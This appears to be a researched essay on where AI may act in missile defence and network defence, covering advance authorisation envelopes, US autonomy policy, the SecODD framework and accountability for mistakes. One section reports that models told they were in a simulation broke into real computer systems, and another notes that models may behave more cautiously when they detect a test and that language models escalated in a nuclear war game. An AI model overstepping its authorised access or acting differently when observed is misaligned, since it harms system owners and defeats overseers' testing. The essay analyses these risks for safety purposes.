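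The Pentagon did not make a strong case that AI models were fit for this work either. Its spokesman said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, while Michael said he needed a partner for the autonomous systems that would come "someday". Government lawyers argued at a July hearing that the Pentagon has to trust its supplier because AI models are so large and opaque that it can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). But if testers can't tell whether a supplier has tampered with a model, they will also struggle to show that an untampered one is safe to control interceptors. Changing suppliers doesn't solve that problem, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

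The two sides were closer on who decides than their language suggested. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth wanted suppliers who would never hold a veto. It is reasonable for a company to say what its product isn't ready for and decline to sell it for that use, and for the Pentagon to refuse to depend on a supplier whose terms it finds too narrow. Neither position required the Pentagon to label the company a security risk. Albergotti also relays an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should set such rules, rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive.

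### Which system for which job?

Much of the argument about Claude concerned tasks that a language model would do badly. Michael's examples included defending against a hypersonic missile, defending against a drone swarm, and using a laser to shoot down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. A specialised classifier and optimiser are better suited to all three.

| | Specialised classifier and optimiser | Language model |
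|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often milliseconds, with a limit that engineers can calculate | Often seconds, and longer for longer answers |
| Predictability | A few possible labels, or an assignment of interceptors | Free text that can change with the wording of the request |
| Testability | Millions of simulated cases, and proofs of some properties | Samples from a vast range of possible requests |
| Refusal | Only if engineers build in abstention | Possible without warning |
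| New kinds of information | Only the inputs engineers planned for | Orders, emails and reports in ordinary language |

In the earlier comparison of decision models, GPT-6 Luna was so slow that a crew with 16 seconds to decide would have less than 5 left when its answer arrived. Engineers can make a language model faster and more predictable by having it choose from a fixed list of answers. But the model then loses much of its advantage over a classifier, which can work directly on the radar measurements.

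Specialised systems and language models differ more in how thoroughly they can be tested. The collision-avoidance networks that researchers verified take five numbers as input. A 200-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^800 possible versions. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Specialised systems can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the satellite-image classifiers did under cloud. Their only advantage here is that engineers can describe their inputs and outputs more completely.

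Much of the old test evidence also no longer applies when a language model is replaced. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that a delivered Claude model cannot change on its own, so tests of that model remain relevant. But Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a whole new model. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model by giving it realistic requests and comparing its behaviour with that of earlier models and people. A new model might keep all its predecessor's skills but still refuse a request that the old one accepted.

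Language models are more useful before an attack, when people have time to check their work. They can summarise intelligence reports, check written orders for contradictions and invent raids for crews to practise against. They could also draft handover notes from maintenance records, including the kind of warning the Gettysburg's new shift never got. They can help engineers write an optimiser, which the engineers can then test like any other program. Anthropic said the Pentagon had used Claude for analysing intelligence, planning operations and cyberwarfare, most of which is closer to this preparatory work than to firing interceptors.

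Once the raid begins, specialised software should track the missiles and assign the interceptors, and fixed rules should control when a battery may fire. A language model could still write updates for headquarters, as long as the launchers don't wait for it or accept commands from it. Language models have a larger role in cyber defence, within the kind of fixed rules that Canale and Huynh's team tested.

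### When the model thinks it is an exercise

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that leading language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, quickly favoured launching warheads in a nuclear war game at King's College London. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, was concerned that such advice could influence the decision even if the rules leave it to a human.

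The result is a reason for caution when asking a language model what an adversary intends, because a model that readily escalates may also be too ready to see an attack. But the game can't show how well a model would intercept missiles, because the models were choosing whether to attack, while an interceptor crew is trying to stop an attack that may already be under way. The models' willingness to launch warheads doesn't show how often they would mistake an airliner for a missile, or whether they would answer in time. A model that treats the game as fiction may also choose differently when it believes the danger is real.

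A model can be wrong about whether its situation is real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned. The cases show that a model can give too much weight to what it was told at the start and too little to what it sees afterwards. They don't measure how a model would perform in missile defence or when containing an intruder, because these models were attacking computers.

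A calculation shows why the model should have stopped to ask. Suppose it initially estimates a 1% chance that its surroundings are real, then sees a sign that is 50 times as likely on a real network as in a simulation. The chance rises to about 34%. If attacking a real network does 20 times as much harm as interrupting a test, the model should stop once the chance reaches 4.8%.

Confusing an exercise with reality is a particular danger in missile defence if crews practise with simulated raids on the equipment they would use in a war. A model that takes an exercise for a real attack could recommend firing a live interceptor at a missile that doesn't exist. If it takes a real attack for an exercise, it might recommend firing interceptors too freely or treat a doubtful track as part of the script. An enemy could encourage this mistake by planting messages marked as exercise traffic. A classifier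 that receives only radar measurements can't be misled by such messages, though simulated measurements fed into the live system can fool it.

The confusion also weakens the evidence from testing. If a model behaves more cautiously when it detects a test, 3,000 trials without a failure show only how it behaves when it detects one. Engineers can check for this by disconnecting the launchers, running the same raid once labelled as an exercise and once as real, and comparing the recommendations, which should be the same.

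Safety should not depend on the model correctly guessing whether a situation is real or a test. During a drill, the crew can physically disconnect the launchers, and a cyber team can check that its test network has no route to the internet. Stopping to ask does little harm in a security test, but a crew with 16 seconds can't use them to check whether the attack is real, so it has to know before the shift begins whether the equipment is live.

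## Which actions should be authorised in advance, and by whom?

A crew with 16 seconds has no time to debate what it may shoot at, so its superiors must decide beforehand for whole classes of cases. One such decision might be to fire at any ballistic missile descending towards the base. An authorised envelope is a written set of these decisions that lists the targets, places and times covered, the actions the system may take, and the conditions under which it must stop.

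An advance authorisation might allow a battery defending an airbase to fire two interceptors at any track that is falling faster than 1.5 km per second and will land within 10 km of the runway. It might last one night and lapse immediately if two radars disagree or the identification system fails.

Narrowing the envelope can save time. In the earlier radar example, one track in 1,000 was an attack, and a crew that needed 95.2% confidence had to wait for ten looks, or 20 seconds. Suppose the commander bans friendly aircraft from a zone around the base and limits the envelope to that zone. Far fewer harmless tracks appear there, so one track in ten is an attack. Five looks turn odds of 1 to 9 into 243 to 9, a 96% probability, and the crew can fire 10 seconds sooner. The extra risk falls on any friendly jet that strays into the zone. Its chance of being mistaken for a missile could be as high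 as 0.4% after five looks, compared with 0.002% after ten.

A rule for a whole class of cases also doesn't account for unusual ones. If a damaged friendly jet fits the description of a missile, the software will treat it as one, and whoever wrote the rule won't be there to notice the error.

### What American policy allows

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Its main control is that three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces start using it.

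Some defences against fast attacks are exempt from that review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons may select equipment but not people as targets, and an operator must be able to stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable. Commanders need further approval to use them outside these limits.

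A Patriot battery at an airbase fits the exemption well, but interceptors in orbit do not, because they would defend a continent rather than a base, and an operator with 30 seconds or less may be unable to stop a mistaken shot. Orbital interceptors would probably need the full review, or a waiver from the Deputy Secretary of Defense on grounds of urgent military need.

The directive also distinguishes between selecting a group of targets and authorising fire at a class of targets. If an operator selects ten missiles rising from one base, a weapon that then shoots only at those ten counts as semi-autonomous. If a commander authorises fire at any ballistic missile, the weapon counts as autonomous, because the directive doesn't treat a general type of target as a group. Most authorised envelopes therefore permit autonomous fire, even when a general has approved them in full.

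The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days, until 3 September, for updating the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that the update should explicitly cover the software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them. People still tend to apply the directive to the drone or missile that does the damage, although the directive's definition depends on who selects the target. The proposal would matter a great deal for Golden Dome, where one command program could direct many kinds of interceptor, because reviewing each interceptor alone would miss the program that chooses their targets.

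Congress may also set rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee voted in June to require a means of stopping autonomous weapons, a manual fallback, and records of how the software selected its targets. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text's passage was uncertain. For now, most of the limits are policies that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, argues that federal law does not clearly prohibit AI weapons from killing people without real human control.

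### Nuclear weapons, the law of war and civilian networks

American policy is firmer on nuclear weapons. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The promise doesn't cover interceptors without nuclear warheads. But missile-defence crews and the president rely on some of the same satellites and radars, so software that mislabels a rocket could mislead both. The word "informing" implies that a person should check the label before it reaches the president.

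During a war, the law of armed conflict also applies to interception. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions counts violence in defence as an attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. An incoming missile is plainly a lawful target, so the difficult duty is to verify that the track is a missile.

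Very little verification is feasible in 16 seconds, but the day before, commanders can collect flight plans, check that the radar faces the right way and ask for the airspace to be closed. The people who write the envelope therefore carry much of the legal duty of care. The Pentagon's directive likewise requires care from anyone who authorises or directs the use of an autonomous weapon, as well as from its operator.

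Companies defending their own networks face looser rules on automated response. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk systems. But it does not count components used only for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure, which probably exempts much automated containment from those requirements. NIS2, an EU directive, requires operators of important services to manage cyber risks and to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A mistaken shutdown that badly disrupted a service could count as a significant incident.

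Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, reviewed rules and standards of this kind and found that none settles whether software may take a particular containment action at a given moment. The organisation has to decide that itself, and it can give permission only for its own systems. Laws against unauthorised access generally forbid it to shut down someone else's server, however good the evidence.

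### Who decides that the threat has grown?

General Guetlein described his plan for Golden Dome at a conference on 14 September 2026. It would require full human approval in peacetime and allow more and more automation during an attack, which in effect widens the range of actions authorised in advance.

The base rate is a good reason for this, because the same radar measurements can justify firing at a rocket launched with 50 others during a war, but not at a single rocket in peacetime.

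Gopalaswamy and Dant object that Guetlein has not settled who makes the change, and add that somebody must also decide which engagements the system should still refuse afterwards. They point to Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, where drones flew overhead on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. People at the base detected them but could not tell what they were for, and nobody there had the authority to act. They also looked through Golden Dome's contract awards and found interceptors, satellites and launches, but no rule for connecting a sensor to a weapon. This is weak evidence that no rule exists, because the Pentagon could be writing one in secret, but it suggests that contractors are building the weapons first.

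Their other worry is that an enemy could learn the trigger and exploit it. Suppose the system becomes automatic after five launches in two minutes. An enemy could fire four missiles while the defence still waits for approval. It could instead fire five cheap rockets to switch on automatic mode, then send decoys to use up the interceptors. Keeping the trigger secret helps, but an enemy can probe for it by watching how the defence reacts to exercises and small attacks. A commander who also considers diplomatic news and intelligence is harder to manipulate than a count of launches. This is a reason to let software propose the switch to automatic mode and have a person order it.

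### Changing modes, step by step

The table gives invented rules for several batteries facing missiles with a range of 600 km.

| Step | Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two satellites report at least three launches towards the region | One faulty sensor or one stray rocket |
| Authority | The duty commander orders the change, or a named deputy if the commander hasn't answered in 30 seconds | Nobody being in charge |
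| Notice | Each crew confirms the new mode before its battery enters it | A crew that thinks it is in the old mode |
| Expiry | The mode ends after 30 minutes unless the commander renews it, but not while a missile is approaching | A temporary permission that lasts for days |
| Return | After the last missile, crews account for every interceptor in flight and confirm that each shot needs approval again | A late shot at a returning aircraft |

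These missiles fly for about six minutes. Suppose the satellites report the launch after 60 seconds, the commander does not answer for 30 seconds, the deputy takes 60 seconds to decide, and the crews confirm within 30 seconds. The mode change is complete after three minutes, more than two minutes before the battery's radar first detects the missiles. So a person can decide on the mode, even though nobody will have time to investigate each shot.

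The notice has to say exactly what may now fire, because an order to make launchers "ready" led to the loss of an F/A-18 in 2003. The rules must also cover a battery that doesn't receive the notice. If it stays in the old mode, an enemy can keep it waiting for approval by jamming the link. If it switches to automatic whenever the link fails, an enemy can use jamming to turn on a mode the commander withheld. A compromise is to give isolated batteries narrower permission to fire, such as only at tracks that are clearly about to hit the base.

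An expiry time on advance authorisation matters because small risks add up. If automatic mode has a 0.5% chance of hitting a friendly aircraft in each hour, the chance of at least one such hit is about 0.25% over half an hour and 39% over 100 hours.

The sequence doesn't work for interceptors in orbit. A solid-fuel missile leaves at most 30 seconds to decide, and a surprise attack begins while the defence is still in peacetime mode. Commanders could switch modes earlier if intelligence showed that a country was preparing to launch. Without that warning, they must either leave the first missiles to later layers of defence or let the software change its own mode. If the software can do that, the system is "100% human-in-the-loop" only when there is no attack.

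### An envelope for a company's network

SecODD, by Kang and colleagues, applies an idea from self-driving cars to cyber defence. A car's makers declare the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as dry motorways, and engineers call these its operational design domain. The table simplifies the paper's example of a company's envelope.

| | The software may act alone | Outside the envelope |
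|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines and accounts | Customer-facing services, powerful accounts on live systems |
| Times | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases |
| Data | Public, internal and other low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke every credential, change rules shared with other organisations |

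An action has to meet all four criteria. Isolating a test machine is normally fine, but not during a migration. The company can write exceptions, such as allowing the software to isolate a live server if it detects severe signs of ransomware and a recent check has confirmed that its own systems are trustworthy.

The software is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes and a person approves. In the reversible state, it may act alone if the company can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it may take more serious actions that the company has authorised beforehand, and people must review them afterwards. In the halt state, it loses almost all its powers. Alarms, human overrides and failed updates can move it from one state to another.

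SecODD also asks the company to measure the probability that a qualified person can override the software in time. If a qualified analyst responds within 60 seconds in 150 of 200 drills, and the override command works 96% of the time, that probability is 0.75 × 0.96, or 72%. Measuring it is far better than having a policy that only requires "human oversight", because a manager can see when the probability drops, for example at night. But the measure does not include whether the analyst recognises the mistake. If the analyst spots only 30% of wrong actions, as in the earlier calculation, the chance of stopping one is about 22%. Kang and colleagues define the measure but report no values from a real security team.

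The company must also rehearse undoing each reversible action. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses permission to act alone until it passes a new test. A log that the software cannot alter records its inputs, confidence level, version and actions, and whether anyone intervened.

### A migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which software detects a critical server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does when it encrypts them. The software cuts the server off the network, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that programs use to log in. But staff were moving the files in an approved migration, and the response knocks out a service that customers rely on.

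According to the audit, the action fell outside the permitted conditions because the software had not been given information about the migration. The log, the human override and the rollback all pass, though these results are illustrations, not measurements. Kang and colleagues mainly blame the company for not connecting its calendar of planned changes to the software. They recommend limiting the software to advice when that calendar is missing, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware before it acts.

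They also classify the response as reversible, which seems wrong by their own definitions. Their example of a high-impact action is freezing this kind of account on a critical system. High-impact actions that affect accounts or customer-facing services need two people's approval, and either person might have known about the migration. The mistake may therefore have begun before the server renamed any files, when somebody put the action in the wrong category.

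An attacker could exploit the proposed fixes. An intruder who can delete the calendar, or add a false migration to it, can make the software wait for a person while real ransomware spreads. This is Gopalaswamy and Dant's objection on a smaller scale. The company should let very few people edit the calendar, and alert an analyst whenever a planned change removes the software's permission to act.

### When nobody can undo the action

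Reversible actions deserve wider autonomy because a quick reversal reduces the harm from a false alarm:

C_false = harm per hour × hours until reversal + lasting harm

Suppose disconnecting a server wastes 100 hours of work for each hour it is offline but does no lasting harm, and a missed attack would waste 1,000 hours of work. If staff reliably reconnect the server within six minutes, a false alarm wastes at most 10 hours of work, and the software should act once an attack is about 1% likely. If nobody notices for ten hours, a false alarm wastes 1,000 hours of work, and the threshold rises to 50%. A company that practises reversing disconnections quickly can therefore safely let its software act on much weaker evidence. This no longer holds if the software repeats one mistake on a thousand servers, because staff can't reconnect them all in six minutes.

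When an interceptor hits an airliner, all the harm is lasting, but parts of SecODD still apply to missile defence. Commanders can list permitted targets, places, times and actions. Instead of data sensitivity, they can list which sensors must be working, so that a ship with an unreliable identification system, like the Gettysburg, loses permission to fire automatically at anything that might be an aircraft. The log applies in full, as does the measured chance of an override, though that chance may be very low.

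Only the steps before launch and, to some extent, the interceptor's flight are reversible. Software can turn a radar towards a track, sound a siren or prepare a launcher, and people can undo all of these. Firing as soon as tracking is complete would give the crew in the Patriot-like example about 27 seconds to abort a mistaken shot, instead of 16 seconds to approve a shot. But if the crew doesn't respond, the interceptor hits whatever it was fired at. Engineers could make it destroy itself unless the crew confirms the target during the flight, but then an enemy could protect its missiles by jamming the confirmation.

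Every hit is a high-impact action because it cannot be undone, and review afterwards can only help the next crew. The limits authorised in advance must therefore prevent the kind of harm that rollback could reverse on a network. Automatic fire near airliners should be restricted to a small closed zone and a short period, and should require more than one kind of sensor. The limits can be wider for intercepting warheads coasting through space, since a mistaken shot there rarely kills anyone.

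### Who answers for a mistake inside the envelope?

If software fires outside its envelope, investigators can look for the person who allowed it or the engineer whose safeguard failed. A mistake inside the envelope is harder, because everyone may have followed the rules. Kang and colleagues propose a score for how strongly the organisation using the software should answer for an action:

score = a × (1 if the action was outside the envelope) + b × (1 − chance of override) + c × (1 if required safeguards failed)

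The organisation's policy sets the weights a, b and c. If each is 1 and the chance of override is 72%, the mistaken isolation scores 1.28. If the envelope had permitted action during migrations, the same isolation would have scored 0.28, although customers would have lost the same service. The score is meant to guide an investigation, not to set damages. But an organisation could lower its score by writing a more permissive envelope, so investigators also need to ask who wrote the envelope and whether it was reasonable.

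Investigators can check whether a system made more mistakes than expected only if the people who authorised its actions in advance wrote down how many they expected. Suppose a commander accepts that one automatic shot in 1,000 may hit a friendly aircraft, because waiting would let far more missiles through. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the commander and the officials who approved that choice should answer for the loss, even if the choice was sensible. If the true rate is one in 100, the testers and developers have to explain why their estimate was wrong. The operator should answer for ignoring a clear warning when there was time to act on it, but not merely for being on duty.

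The White House memorandum does little to settle this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads it as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command, but the accountability clause concerns censorship, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and doesn't mention a mistaken shot. The memorandum also directs agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling or substantially changing a military AI system without the government's approval. Having approved a change, the government would find it harder to blame the supplier for it.

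The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* recommends naming, before a crisis, one authority who can order an automated decision, override it and answer for it. It also recommends recording the system's observations, its confidence level, the options it considered, their scores and the model version in use. An explanation that a second AI model writes afterwards can't replace these records, because it may be plausible without being true. With the records, investigators could tell a poor choice from a reasonable one based on bad data. The Senate committee's bill would add a register of failures and near misses, which could finally include some of the mistakes that crews caught in time.

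A commander who must sign for every friendly aircraft the software might hit, but not for the missiles it might miss, will authorise it to fire in very few situations and let missiles through. The document should therefore give the expected misses next to the expected false alarms, and the same person should sign for both. For a missile-defence battery, that person can be a military commander. Elected leaders should decide, long before any launch, whether software may fire at a single rocket rising from China in peacetime, because a mistaken shot could start a war. In a hospital, the security team can decide when software may disconnect office laptops, but the people responsible for patients should decide whether it may ever disconnect the wards.
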